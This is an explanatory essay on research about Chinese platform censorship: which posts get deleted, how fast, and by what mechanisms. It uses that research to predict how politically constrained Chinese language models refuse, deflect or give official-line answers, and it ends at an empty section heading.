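# What research on Chinese internet censorship predicts about politically constrained language models

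## Deleted posts and refused requests: the background

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi, a language model developed in China, to help organise a lawful petition. When the request named Canadian cities, Kimi gave a practical framework for the campaign. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities but kept the activity the same, Kimi withheld the framework and directed the user to officially approved channels. One such pair of prompts describes a peaceful petition about campaign-finance rules, set in Ottawa and Calgary in one version and in Dalian and Xiamen in the other.

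Kimi's second reply resembles something political scientists know from Chinese social media. For more than a decade, they have measured which posts platforms delete and used the pattern to infer what the state wants to prevent. People now also bring political questions, and tasks such as drafting a petition, to language models. Whether the findings about platforms hold for models depends on how platforms and models work, and on what the state asks of the companies that run them.

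### How China controls online speech

The best-known part of the Chinese system is the Great Firewall, the equipment that inspects internet traffic crossing the country's border and breaks connections that carry banned material. Traffic within China, such as a message from Guangzhou to Shanghai, does not pass through it. *The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025) distinguishes this border filtering from "service-level censorship", in which the company that runs an app, a blog or a game removes content on the state's behalf. The research on deleted posts concerns service-level censorship.

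The party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs, sets the limits. The Party's Publicity Department takes the lead in deciding what is forbidden, according to The China Project's *Inside China's ever-evolving censorship apparatus*. Since 2014 the main internet regulator has been the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC. Its 2020 rules, detailed in Batke and Edelson's *I. Meatspace*, list eleven kinds of "illegal" content that platforms must not transmit. These include subverting the regime, demeaning "heroes and martyrs", spreading rumours, obscenity and gambling, and the last is anything else that laws or regulations prohibit. The rules also list nine kinds of "negative" content that platforms must resist, such as sensational headlines and celebrity gossip.

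Companies must guess what such wording covers. In mid-2023, official cremation statistics began to disappear from government websites and social media after they showed a jump in deaths that contradicted the government's account of how its zero-COVID policy ended. None of the eleven categories mentions cremations. The authorities do send instructions about particular cases, but companies mostly have to draw up their own lists of banned words and images, and researchers have found that these lists differ between companies and change over time. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, suggest why this might suit the state. If companies had an official list, they could leave up anything missing from it and say they had followed the rules. Without one, they are liable for illegal content whether or not they knew it was banned, so they have reason to delete anything that might be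 illegal.

Regulators check whether platforms censor as required. In 2020 the CAC hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a system that would post banned material to commercial platforms and test how they responded. A platform that fails may be fined, removed from app stores or forced to close, and the head of one video-streaming company was sentenced to 42 months in prison because too much pornography had circulated on the site. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raise the maximum fine for failing to stop, remove and report prohibited content from 500,000 to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars), according to the law firm DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). Another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), adds that the top fine applies where the consequences are "particularly serious".

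This arrangement is called delegated censorship. The state sets the limits, and private firms must detect and remove what crosses them. For *Delegated Censorship*, Sun and Zhao ran their own online political publication, recorded which articles the censors stopped, tested articles against one another and interviewed officials. They found that the level of scrutiny varied with the timing, the target and the stage of publication.

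Delegation also leaves firms some room to follow their own interests, such as allowing lively discussion because it keeps users on a platform. Batke and Edelson cite the social scientist Blake Miller, who examined censored posts and company chat logs from Weibo, a large microblogging service, and found that platforms disobeyed directives when the market rewarded it. A deleted post is therefore evidence of what a company decided under pressure, and the company may have censored more or less than the state wanted.

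### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It learns patterns from a very large body of examples, so its developer does not write a rule for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the program learns these patterns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. These strengths are numbers called weights.

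In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of general text. After a poor prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The model acquires grammar and facts this way, along with the gaps and slant of the text. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of deletion have left some subjects, including protests, largely absent from the Chinese text available for training. A model can therefore lack information about an event even if no one trained it to avoid the subject.

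A language model trained only on general text is good at continuing text but bad at being an assistant; given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training comes next and shapes what the model will and will not say. Typically the developer supplies examples of good replies, has people or other models score the model's own attempts, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The same technique can teach a model to be polite, to decline a request for bomb-making instructions, or to decline a question about the Tiananmen massacre of 1989.

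Some developers keep the finished weights on their own servers, while others publish them. Anyone with suitable computers can download a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, run it in private and train it further. The developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model they reach only through a company's website.

A serving filter is software, separate from a deployed model, that blocks inputs or outputs. Batke and Edelson write that in Chinese chatbots, such software checks both the user's messages and the model's replies for sensitive words and disconnects the chat when it finds them. They call this a "post-training" mechanism because it runs after training is over, though it involves no training. Users can sometimes see what looks like a filter at work. For example, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek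 has written an answer, deleted it seconds later and suggested changing the subject.

A filter on a company's Chinese servers doesn't affect copies of the model run elsewhere, and the same Chinese chatbot does give less censored answers on a foreign server. A restriction in the model's weights, however, is present in every copy. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that a study called R1dacted traced the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, the model that brought its maker worldwide attention in January 2025, to both the weights and the company's own service.

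### Refusal, deflection and the official line

Suppose residents of a Chinese town have protested against a planned waste incinerator, and someone asks a chatbot to summarise their complaints. If the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, I can't discuss this topic," that is a refusal, a response that openly declines the request. An error message from a serving filter also counts as a refusal, because the user can see that the request has failed.

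The chatbot might instead explain how incinerators work and recommend the city's complaints hotline, but leave out what the residents said. This would be a deflection, a response that withholds the requested help without openly refusing.

The model might instead write three paragraphs saying that the plant meets national standards, that officials have consulted the public and that local people welcome the jobs. An official-line answer like this is fluent, but it gives the state's account in place of the facts or views the user asked for. A reader who had never heard of the protest would have no reason to think anything was missing.

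Some replies are harder to classify than others. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from inside and outside China. One Chinese model, ChatGLM, apologised and replied that as an AI assistant it could only provide "objective information", which is clearly a refusal. Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and gave the official line that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. But another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology, which the state has never claimed. Pan and Xu treat such fabrications as a possible sign of censorship because they keep the correct information from the user, but they acknowledge that models also fabricate answers when they have had little relevant training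 data.

Researchers also define refusal differently, and their figures are hard to compare without knowing the definitions. Liu and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it only points to official channels or answers a safer question. They would count the incinerator reply with the hotline as a refusal, although it is a deflection by the definition above. They treat hedged replies that give part of the help separately.

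### From finished posts to requests for help

The platform research can be expected to apply to language models because the same state is using the same method. Pan and Xu describe China's rules for AI as an extension of its censorship regime, in which companies again restrict content and the CAC again supervises the companies. Several of the companies are also the same. ByteDance runs the video platform Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, and Tencent runs WeChat and the chatbot Yuanbao. In September 2026, the CAC reported on a national campaign against the misuse of AI. It said that social platforms had improved their detection systems and that chatbot services had tightened their review of training material and output, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. This is good evidence that one regulator supervises both kinds of service. It is weak evidence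 about which political content either of them suppresses, because the campaign's declared targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors.

If firms apply their old priorities to language models, a model should be most restrictive where platforms were. The most influential finding about platforms, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, is that even very negative criticism of the government could stay online, while posts that could bring people together for collective action tended to disappear. Batke and Edelson dispute the conclusion many drew from this, that censorship exists mainly to prevent protest. They think China's leaders want to change what citizens know, and even what they think. Someone who accepts the first view would expect a model to be restrictive when a user asks for help with organising, while on the second view a plain factual question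 might be just as sensitive.

However, findings about platforms may not apply to models, because a platform judges a finished post, whereas a model decides what help to give. The post has an author and an audience, and moderators can see how much engagement it gets. Sandy Lu, an analyst who follows Weibo, told Batke and Edelson that the platform's moderators target the most sensitive posts with the highest engagement, which stops a conversation at its source. A model usually has only a single request, from a person it has little information about, before any text exists that could spread. Restrictions then affect drafting, translating and planning, ordinary tasks that platform moderation never reached.

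Rulers and model developers may also have different incentives. Rulers can learn from public complaints which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing, so they can benefit from tolerating some criticism. A developer gets no such benefit from answering a critical question, and risks a penalty if the answer goes too far. Liu and colleagues therefore expect models to refuse more widely than the state's priorities would require. The argument is plausible but not decisive, since platform companies face similar penalties and have still left a good deal of criticism online. Perhaps they do so because lively discussion has commercial value, whereas a single awkward political answer is worth very little to a chatbot company.

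Deleted posts and refused requests also call for different research methods. Outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made a request sees the refusal. Researchers who study models have to send the requests themselves, so they control the wording but learn little about what real users ask.

### Value imposition by states and by companies

Pan and Xu reserve the word censorship for restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. Batke and Edelson similarly require that the government has asked for the restriction, formally or informally, and that the company faces real consequences if it does not comply. When a company removes posts under its own rules, they call it content moderation.

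Value imposition is a broader idea: building the political preferences of one party, whether a state or a private developer, into a model that other people rely on. For example, a company's owner might support a particular candidate and have the staff post-train its chatbot to play down that candidate's scandals, without any government request or threat from a regulator. Voters who consult the chatbot would still get a slanted answer, and could find the slant as hard to notice as the person who asked about the incinerator did.

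Batke and Edelson have a good reason for treating the state and companies separately. Users who dislike a platform's policies can switch to another, but getting away from censorship laws might mean moving to another country, and people who break those laws may go to jail. Switching is harder with language models, because firms build products on other firms' models and people do not always know whose model they are using. GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists, runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Pan and Xu mention it as a case where outsiders worried about inherited censorship.

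Not every refusal imposes values. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent is not taking a political side. A rule against helping anyone organise a boycott is a less clear case, because it is worded neutrally but suits people who already hold power better than those who want to challenge them. A political pattern in a model's refusals does not by itself show that anyone intended it. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more often when a request concerned China, though the increase was much smaller than in the Chinese models. An experiment on a model's replies cannot establish whether anyone at the American companies chose this.

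## Which posts Chinese platforms delete, and why

To study deletion, researchers need a copy of each post from before it disappeared. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) used an automated system to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, mostly blogs and discussion forums, in the first half of 2011. The system then repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. It could copy posts before censors deleted them because the censors mostly read posts by hand and could take a day to act. Sites usually replaced a deleted post with a notice, sometimes decorated with cartoon police officers, so the researchers could tell a deletion from a broken server.

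They wanted to decide between two explanations of what the censorship is for. According to the "state critique" theory, the government removes posts that find fault with the state, its leaders or its policies, so that the remaining posts are more flattering. Deletion then depends on a post's valence, meaning whether it supports or opposes the government. According to the rival theory, deletion depends on a post's collective-action potential, meaning how far it could help people organise or act together, whatever side it takes. Earlier writers had not managed to separate the two, which is hard to do because a call to protest is usually also a complaint.

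### Bursts of discussion

King and colleagues chose 85 topics, because a random sample of all Chinese social media posts would contain too few on any one subject to be useful. Before collecting posts, they ranked each topic as high, medium or low in political sensitivity. The dissident artist Ai Weiwei was ranked high, the one-child policy medium and a popular online game low. Keyword searches covering six months produced 3,674,698 posts, and the researchers randomly selected 127,283 of them for closer study.

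Platforms deleted about 13% of all posts. The rate was 16% for topics the researchers ranked as low-sensitivity, 17% for medium and 24% for high, so their ranking was a surprisingly weak predictor of deletion. All three rates exceed 13% because the researchers had picked topics that people were already discussing. If censors removed whatever touched on politics, the gap between posts about an online game and posts about a famous dissident should have been much wider.

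Timing was more informative. Online discussion of a topic tends to stay steady for weeks and then jump when something happens. King and colleagues found 87 such bursts, in 67 of the 85 topics. A burst was roughly a period in which the daily number of posts rose more than three standard deviations (a measure of normal day-to-day variation) above its usual level. They read the posts in each burst, identified the event that set it off, and sorted the events into five kinds: those with collective-action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, and other news.

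An event counted as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or an organised crowd offline, concerned someone who had previously organised or incited such action, or touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before. Two people who knew Chinese politics applied the rules independently and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. They disagreed about an incident in which students threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall. The incident was both criticism of a censor and, on a small scale, collective action.

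These rules classify events, and each post gets the label of the event it is about. King and colleagues think the censors work in much the same way. Two moderators can easily agree on whether a post is about a riot but would often disagree on whether it might encourage one.

For each burst, the researchers subtracted the percentage of posts that platforms deleted at other times, typically 3 to 5%, from the percentage they deleted during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, equivalent to a rise from 4% to 31%. It averaged −1 for policy and −4 for other news, so a surge of interest in those subjects brought no extra deletion.

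The events with the most heavily deleted posts included protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck killed a Mongol herder, and riots by migrant workers in the city of Zengcheng. Platforms also heavily deleted a rumour that had nothing to do with the state. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that its iodine would protect them from radiation. Local sites deleted this rumour more than national ones did. All posts supporting the environmental activist Chen Fei disappeared from a local site in Wenzhou, even though the central government also supported Chen. King and colleagues suspect the reason was Chen's record of organising, which included founding an environmental group with more than 400 members.

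Platforms mostly left up the bursts of posts about a possible reversal of the one-child policy, migrant children's access to Beijing's entrance exam, and rising power prices, which were contentious but didn't involve collective action.

### Why it matters that supportive posts disappear

The burst figures alone cannot distinguish between the two theories. People who write about a riot are often angry with the officials who provoked it, so censors who cared only about criticism would also delete many posts during riots. Telling the theories apart requires looking at posts that praise the government during a protest and posts that attack it when there is no protest.

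Nobody could read all the posts, so King and colleagues coded a small number by hand as critical, supportive or neither, and used a statistical method to estimate the proportions in the rest. This gave them the share of deleted posts that were critical, whereas the theories concern the share of critical posts that platforms deleted. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) / P(critical)

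Suppose that 600 of 1,000 posts are critical, and that platforms delete 180 of these and 120 of the other 400. They have deleted 30% of each group, so critical posts make up 60% of both the deleted posts and the surviving ones. In this example, critical posts make up most of the deletions only because they make up most of the discussion.

| Type of post | State critique theory predicts | Collective-action theory predicts | Share deleted |
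|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, about a collective-action event | Deletion | Deletion | About 80% |
| Supportive, about a collective-action event | No deletion | Deletion | About 80% |
| Critical, about another event | Deletion | No deletion | About 10% |
| Supportive, about another event | No deletion | No deletion | About 10% |

The 80% is an average over three events: Ai Weiwei's arrest, the Inner Mongolia protests and a bombing in Fuzhou by a man whose home the authorities had demolished. The 10% comes from discussions of the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. When King and colleagues drew posts at random from all the bursts, they again found a large gap between the two kinds of event and no significant gap between critics and supporters.

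Individual posts make the result easier to believe. One blogger called the city government of Yulin, in Shaanxi province, shameless and greedy and said all its officials had mistresses. Another accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of constitutional democracy and brought up Tiananmen. Platforms left both posts online but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government for raising compensation to people who lose their homes. They also deleted one that repeated an official accusation of bribery against Ran Jianxin, a local leader whose death in police custody had set off protests.

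Platforms still deleted roughly one critical post in ten. The study covered only posts that had appeared in public, so it could not count what people decided not to write or what a filter had stopped before publication. It also did not examine the arrest of bloggers. King and colleagues concede that the discussions they could not see are probably the ones that most interest the government.

### An experiment with 1,200 posts

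Filters that act before publication were a particular worry because they might have removed most of the harsh criticism. The critical posts that researchers could count would then have been mostly mild, and censors would have had little reason to delete them. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) avoided this problem by writing the posts themselves.

The researchers opened two accounts at each of 100 sites, including the three leading microblogging services. In three rounds between April and July 2013, they searched the news for heavily discussed events, and native speakers of Chinese wrote 1,200 unique posts about them. The writers modeled the posts on real ones, including some that censors had removed. Four of the events had collective-action potential: the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire in protest, a village's fight over farmland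 taken for a golf course, a deadly clash in Xinjiang, and an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment. Eight others, such as new fines for running yellow lights and a fall in the stock market, did not.

Each account submitted one post supporting the government and one opposing it, about different events. The experiment randomized which post concerned the collective-action event, which events the posts covered, and which post went first. Posts in every condition used the same keywords and came from the same group of writers. Any consistent difference in what happened to the posts would therefore have to come from the type of event or from whether the post supported the government, rather than from the habits of people who usually write about protests.

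King and colleagues found that writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticized the government had no detectable effect. They estimated this effect separately for each of the 12 events. Six estimates were positive and six were negative, and all but one of the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

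The team also tested borderline events to find where the effect stops. Posts about the annual 1 July march in Hong Kong, which drew at least 30,000 people, were censored no more often than posts about ordinary policy. The same was true of posts about a protest against child abuse that took place only online, through a series of photographs. Censors seem to have treated posts about an event differently only when it involved a physical crowd on the Chinese mainland.

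Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some submissions for review before publication. They held 40% of everything the team submitted, and 63% of what they held never appeared, so review blocked about a quarter of all the posts. The filters apparently looked for words such as "masses", "Xinjiang" and "corruption", and they even caught posts praising a new anti-corruption policy. This review accounted for almost none of the effect of collective-action events on censorship. King and colleagues conclude that it is a crude tool, whose mistakes human censors later correct, and that it reveals little about the state's goals. That conclusion is reasonable for studying those goals, but someone who lost a post about corruption to a keyword filter was in practice censored for the subject, whatever the state intended.

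To learn more about the tools, the team set up its own discussion forum inside China. It bought a web address, rented server space and installed the software that ordinary forums use, but let nobody outside the team post. Censorship was off by default. An operator could hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day and delete them in batches, and real sites chose very different settings.

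According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, King told an audience in 2013 that the company's support staff readily gave advice when his team called to ask how to stay out of trouble with the government. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, the researchers estimated that Chinese internet firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

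The experiment removes the main doubts about cause and effect, but its result is weaker than the hypothesis it tested. The 2014 paper hypothesizes that censors remove all the posts in a burst about a collective-action event, and an increase of 20 to 40 percentage points falls well short of that. Perhaps new accounts with few readers attracted less attention than real users would have. If so, censorship also depends on who is posting.

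### Why rulers might tolerate complaints and fear crowds

Rulers may tolerate some criticism because they learn from it. King and colleagues draw here on a formal model by Peter Lorentzen, in which a regime allows enough openness to limit local corruption but censors enough to remain stable. They also cite Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, who argue that dictators with little oil or other natural wealth permit freer media because they need their bureaucracies to perform well. Martin Dimitrov goes further, arguing that regimes collapse when people stop bringing them complaints, because by then people no longer regard the state as legitimate.

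Discontent alone does not bring down a government, because someone who protests alone can expect to be punished. Timur Kuran's 1989 theory of revolutions holds that people conceal their opposition until enough others have revealed theirs. For example, in a town of 100 people, one might protest whatever happens, a second might join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on. The first protester would eventually bring out the whole town. But if the second person never heard about the first, the protest would stop at one, even though the town was just as unhappy with the government. Susanne Lohmann applied related reasoning to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989, shortly before East Germany's government fell. The turnout one week gave people evidence about what others would do the next.

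This would explain why censors also delete posts that support the government. A post saying that the police were right to clear the crowd from the town hall still tells readers that there was a crowd. Drawing on Kuran and Lohmann, King and colleagues argue that news of collective action helps it spread, so a censor gains little by separating posts that report it from posts that call for it.

Lorentzen and others have argued that rulers can even benefit from small protests with narrow demands, because they learn which communities are unhappy. This argument is consistent with the deletions if officials want to learn about a protest themselves but keep the news from reaching other towns.

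The theory explains less well why platforms leave open criticism up. In Kuran's account, people keep quiet partly because they do not know how many others agree with them, and thousands of angry posts about a policy would help them find out. The 2014 paper argues that a government that learns of complaints and replaces bad officials probably prevents more unrest than one that only makes the news look better. That may be right, but the researchers measured neither effect.

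Complaints may not need to stay in public view to inform the government. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, analysed leaked records from Weibo. In April 2012, during the scandal that brought down the regional leader Bo Xilai, staff were told in one entry to report three times a day how many posts they had censored, including how many supported Bo and how many ridiculed him. Somebody in authority evidently wanted to know what people thought, and could find out from posts that the public never got to read. A defender of the theory could reply that people would stop writing candidly if their posts always disappeared. Deletion rates cannot settle the matter, because they show that criticism survived but not why. King and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone in the government designed the rule they describe, which may have emerged from the work of many separate censors.

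### How far criticism is really tolerated

*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) points out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study by King and colleagues coincided with official campaigns inviting public criticism. The 2013 study had counted solicited and unsolicited criticism together. If a Chinese ministry publishes a draft law on rents and invites objections, a platform that leaves them online is helping the ministry, and might still delete an attack that nobody had requested.

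Platforms deleted about 10% of critical posts on policy. If, for illustration, half of the critical posts were invited and platforms deleted only 2% of those, they would have deleted 18% of the other half. After reanalysing the aggregate data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend keeping the original thesis in a more conservative form.

Some evidence in the 2014 paper, which predates this objection, is relevant to it. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant. The visit was not a public consultation, but people responded by writing about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts about the visit before censors reached them. They estimated that platforms deleted 18% of posts critical of Xi (confidence interval 13 to 22%), 14% of posts supporting him (8 to 22%) and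 21% of posts that only described the visit. The intervals are wide enough that the true rates for critical and supportive posts could differ by several points in either direction.

Those rates are also somewhat higher than the 6 to 12% that King and colleagues found for bursts about Tibet, Xinjiang and Ai Weiwei that were unrelated to protest. The bursts differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but Xi may have been a risky subject whatever a post said about him.

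The same paper describes a debate in August 2013, after the Party newspaper *People's Daily* published three attacks on constitutional government. Among 9,850 blog posts on political reform, the researchers found many calling for multiparty competition that were still online. They report no deletion rate for such posts, so the example shows only that some survived.

Chinese censors may well treat criticism of the Party's right to rule differently from criticism of how it runs the schools. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, tested this distinction in a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They were inclined to block items that questioned the Party's leading role and to tolerate complaints about public services, and they were far more likely to censor an item that did both. The sample is small, and the experiment measured survey choices rather than actual deletions. Still,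 the result suggests that sorting posts only into "critical" and "supportive" can mislead. If most critical posts concern food prices and local officials, a low average deletion rate for critical posts could hide a high rate for the few that challenge one-party rule.

Yun Tai and King-wa Fu, who studied deletions on WeChat, argue that specific and conflict-laden posts are more likely to be deleted. Many of the examples from 2011 would fit their account as well as they fit King's. Posts about lead poisoning in Jiangsu province, for instance, were heavily deleted, and they named the company whose battery factories had sickened children and described villagers gathering at a factory to demand answers. The post attacking the government of Yulin fits Tai and Fu's account less well, because it survived even though it named the city and was full of hostility. Testing the two accounts against each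 other would require posts that are equally specific and equally angry but differ in whether anybody is organising.

King and colleagues found one kind of criticism that platforms did not tolerate, criticism of the censors. Platforms deleted a large share of posts on that topic throughout the six months, and the share did not rise further during bursts. Pornography was the only other topic of the 85 to show this pattern. Chinese leaders say that pornography harms public morality and young people's health, so its removal is easy to explain. King and colleagues remark that the censors let people criticise every leader except themselves, which is harder to explain by a fear of crowds. Censors may use censorship partly for their own benefit, in which case some deletions reflect their interests and not the state's.

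### Who is speaking

The leaked Weibo records also show the instructions that censors received, which earlier studies had to infer. Managers wrote the records to pass orders from one shift of moderators to the next, and a whistle-blower gave them to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom organisation. The full set contains 8,427 entries from 2011 to 2014. Gallagher and Miller statistically analysed the 2012 entries to see which ones told staff to report a user to the authorities.

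The best predictor of a report was any mention of the user's influence, such as the number of followers. Mentions of extreme language, the number of reposts and "inciting" content also made a report more likely. Three variables for subject matter, including collective action and corruption in local government, had no significant effect. Gallagher and Miller conclude that the state's efforts often depend more on who is posting than on what they post. The official training manuals they examined are consistent with this. According to one, 305 Weibo users had written 5,047 of the 7,584 most widely shared posts in some 30 online controversies. It recommended keeping in regular contact with such people.

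When gossip spread in March 2012 that the television host Yang Lan had taken American citizenship, managers told moderators to delete posts by "small users" and to report the "big users". No protest was expected. Gallagher and Miller suggest that the gossip was awkward for the Party because it implied that even successful insiders wanted a way out of the country.

This challenges the 2013 study less directly than it may appear to, because reporting a user differs from deleting a post. A platform could delete posts according to their subject and report users according to their influence. King and colleagues also already took the speaker into account, since their definition of a collective-action event included anything about a person who had organised protests before. Ai Weiwei's album, for example, counted as a collective-action event only because he had made it.

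The category of "inciting" posts also includes many that the coordination theory would expect censors to delete. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, Weibo's moderators were told to let the news circulate, to hide posts that incited or appealed to drivers in other cities, and to report whoever had first written such a post. Gallagher and Miller treat incitement as a matter of a post's framing rather than its subject, which is why their variable for collective action shows no effect. But a censor worried about coordination would also want to stop an appeal to drivers elsewhere. The instructions do contradict a narrower claim by King and colleagues, who thought that censors could not reliably distinguish reports of collective action from calls for it and would therefore delete both. Weibo's managers, at least on this occasion, expected their staff to make the distinction.

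### Since 2013

Almost all of this evidence comes from before Xi Jinping took power or from his first years in power. King and colleagues collected their main sample in 2011, when Hu Jintao was president, and ran their experiment in 2013. Gueorguiev and Malesky reexamined the earlier data. Shao's experiment is more recent but did not measure deletions.

Some of the last Weibo entries already look different from the 2011 pattern. In January 2014, during the trial of the activist Xu Zhiyong, moderators were told to allow discussion that reflected official media reports and to "make secret anything that does not reflect the official line". Under that instruction, moderators would hide critical posts and leave supportive ones up, even though Xu had organised demonstrations and his trial would have counted as a collective-action event under the 2013 rules. This was one case on one platform, but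 the earlier study found that valence made no difference in cases of this kind.

The Chinese government still feared independent organisation after 2013. Neihan Duanzi was a popular site for jokes and videos that rarely carried criticism of the government or calls to protest. Its users had begun to meet offline, and some recognised one another at junctions by honking their car horns in code. The government shut the site down in April 2018. Gallagher and Miller think the site was no clear threat at the time but could have become one. Like the salt rumour, the case suggests that almost any kind of group can alarm the authorities.

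Other evidence suggests that censorship extends beyond calls to action. The cremation statistics that disappeared in 2023 embarrassed the government but didn't call on anyone to do anything. In *Censoring the Small Stuff*, Yang proposes that expanding censorship beyond obvious political threats leads citizens to regard it as normal. If so, deleting harmless material could serve a political purpose.

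Deletion rates may also have become a poorer measure of control. In *China's Media Censorship*, Qiuqing Tai (2014) examined 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that, over the years, the authorities banned fewer news reports and more often guided how outlets covered the news. If platforms moved in the same direction, or if pro-government posts drowned out the critics, criticism could lose its audience without any rise in deletions.

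The original finding is therefore better supported on crowds than on criticism. Observational studies and a randomised experiment provide good evidence that between 2011 and 2013 Chinese platforms were much more likely to remove posts about crowds on the mainland than posts about policy, and nothing known about later years suggests that this has changed. It is also well established that, on most topics in those years, whether a post supported or criticised the government made little difference to whether it was deleted. It is still disputed whether platforms also tolerated uninvited attacks on Party rule, and the Weibo instruction of 2014 and the missing cremation figures give reason to doubt that their tolerance of criticism has lasted. Evidence from platforms therefore gives firmer grounds for expecting language models to resist requests to organise than for expecting them to help with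 criticism.

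## How platforms enforce the limits

Platforms usually have several chances to stop a post before they delete it. Some enforcement begins with a government order. In August 2023, the Chinese authorities told platforms to carry out "a comprehensive cleanup" of everything about a band called Slap. The order, which Batke and Edelson reproduce, named six songs and covered encyclopedia entries, videos, lyrics, hashtags and merchandise. It allowed posts attacking the band to stay up, so on this subject a post's stance did matter.

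Managers then pass the orders on to staff. *The business of censorship* (2016), by the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that each of the leaked Weibo records Gallagher and Miller analysed covers a ten-hour day shift or a fourteen-hour night shift. Weibo's parent company, Sina, would not verify the records.

### From keyword to closed account

Software compares each new post with the company's list of banned words. Some words trigger it alone and others only in combination. Batke and Edelson cite an interview with a censor at a large search engine, who said that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only when it appears with "Xinjiang".

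*The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when the researchers tried to post banned terms on Weibo in August 2012. Weibo rejected a post containing the title of a Party legal official and displayed a warning that it broke the rules. When they posted "falun", part of the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, they got a message about a delay of a minute or two for "server data synchronization", but the post took more than five hours to appear. A post with the initials of the activist Chen Guangcheng seemed to go through normally, but when the researchers looked for it from a second account, they got a message that it did not exist.

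Human reviewers decide many of the cases that software cannot. The search-engine censor said that front-line reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than four seconds for each in a ten-hour day. At this speed, reviewers can spot a forbidden name but have little time to consider what the writer meant. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) reports that such workers typically earn less than people in comparable jobs.

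When a banned post is circulating, the company also removes its copies. In more than 82% of the repost chains Zhu and colleagues examined, the deletion times had a standard deviation of less than five minutes, so most copies were deleted at nearly the same time. Weibo also searched old posts for newly banned phrases. At 3.25 a.m. on 27 July 2012, it began deleting posts that contained "37 people", apparently a reference to deaths in a Beijing rainstorm. Within five minutes it had removed 44 posts, all between two and five days old. They came from different users and had no picture or parent post in common.

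The company can also act against the user. Zhu and colleagues followed about 3,500 people who wrote on sensitive subjects, and Weibo closed more than 300 of their accounts in roughly two months.

### How quickly posts disappear

The researchers started this group with 25 hand-picked users. They then added people whom those users often reposted and who had already had more than five posts disappear. From 20 July to 8 September 2012, their software requested each user's 50 most recent posts once a minute. It collected 2.38 million posts and could time a deletion to within two minutes.

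The team used Weibo's error messages to help distinguish censorship from deletions by users. "Permission denied" seemed to appear only when Weibo had removed a post, whereas "post does not exist" could also mean that the user had deleted it. The first message appeared for 4.5% of all posts and the second for 8.3%.

Of the posts that Weibo certainly removed, 5% were gone within eight minutes of publication, almost 30% within half an hour and more than 90% within a day. A researcher who checked once a day would have missed most of them. Weibo removed a few a month or more after publication, as one would expect if the company kept searching its archive for new phrases.

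Zhu and colleagues concluded that software must do much of the work, because people alone could not have deleted posts this fast. Weibo users published about 70,000 posts a minute. If a reviewer could read 50 posts a minute, Weibo would have needed 1,400 reviewers working at once, or 4,200 to cover three eight-hour shifts. But deletions slowed in the early morning, when staff seemed to be catching up on the night's posts.

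How quickly Weibo deleted posts varied with the user and the subject. Users who had lost many posts tended to lose new ones sooner, perhaps because Weibo watched them or because they kept using the same words. The number of followers made no significant difference. Weibo began deleting heavily within about three hours of the first posts about the Beijing rainstorms, but took 22 days to do so for a story about factories in Dalian that processed corpses. It deleted posts fastest on subjects that users across Weibo were discussing. Censors may have prioritized these subjects, or ordinary users may have reported more of the posts.

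These figures come from users whom Weibo had censored before, so they are weak evidence about the average user. They also undercount late deletions, because a post was no longer tracked once its author had written 50 more.

### Different firms, different lists

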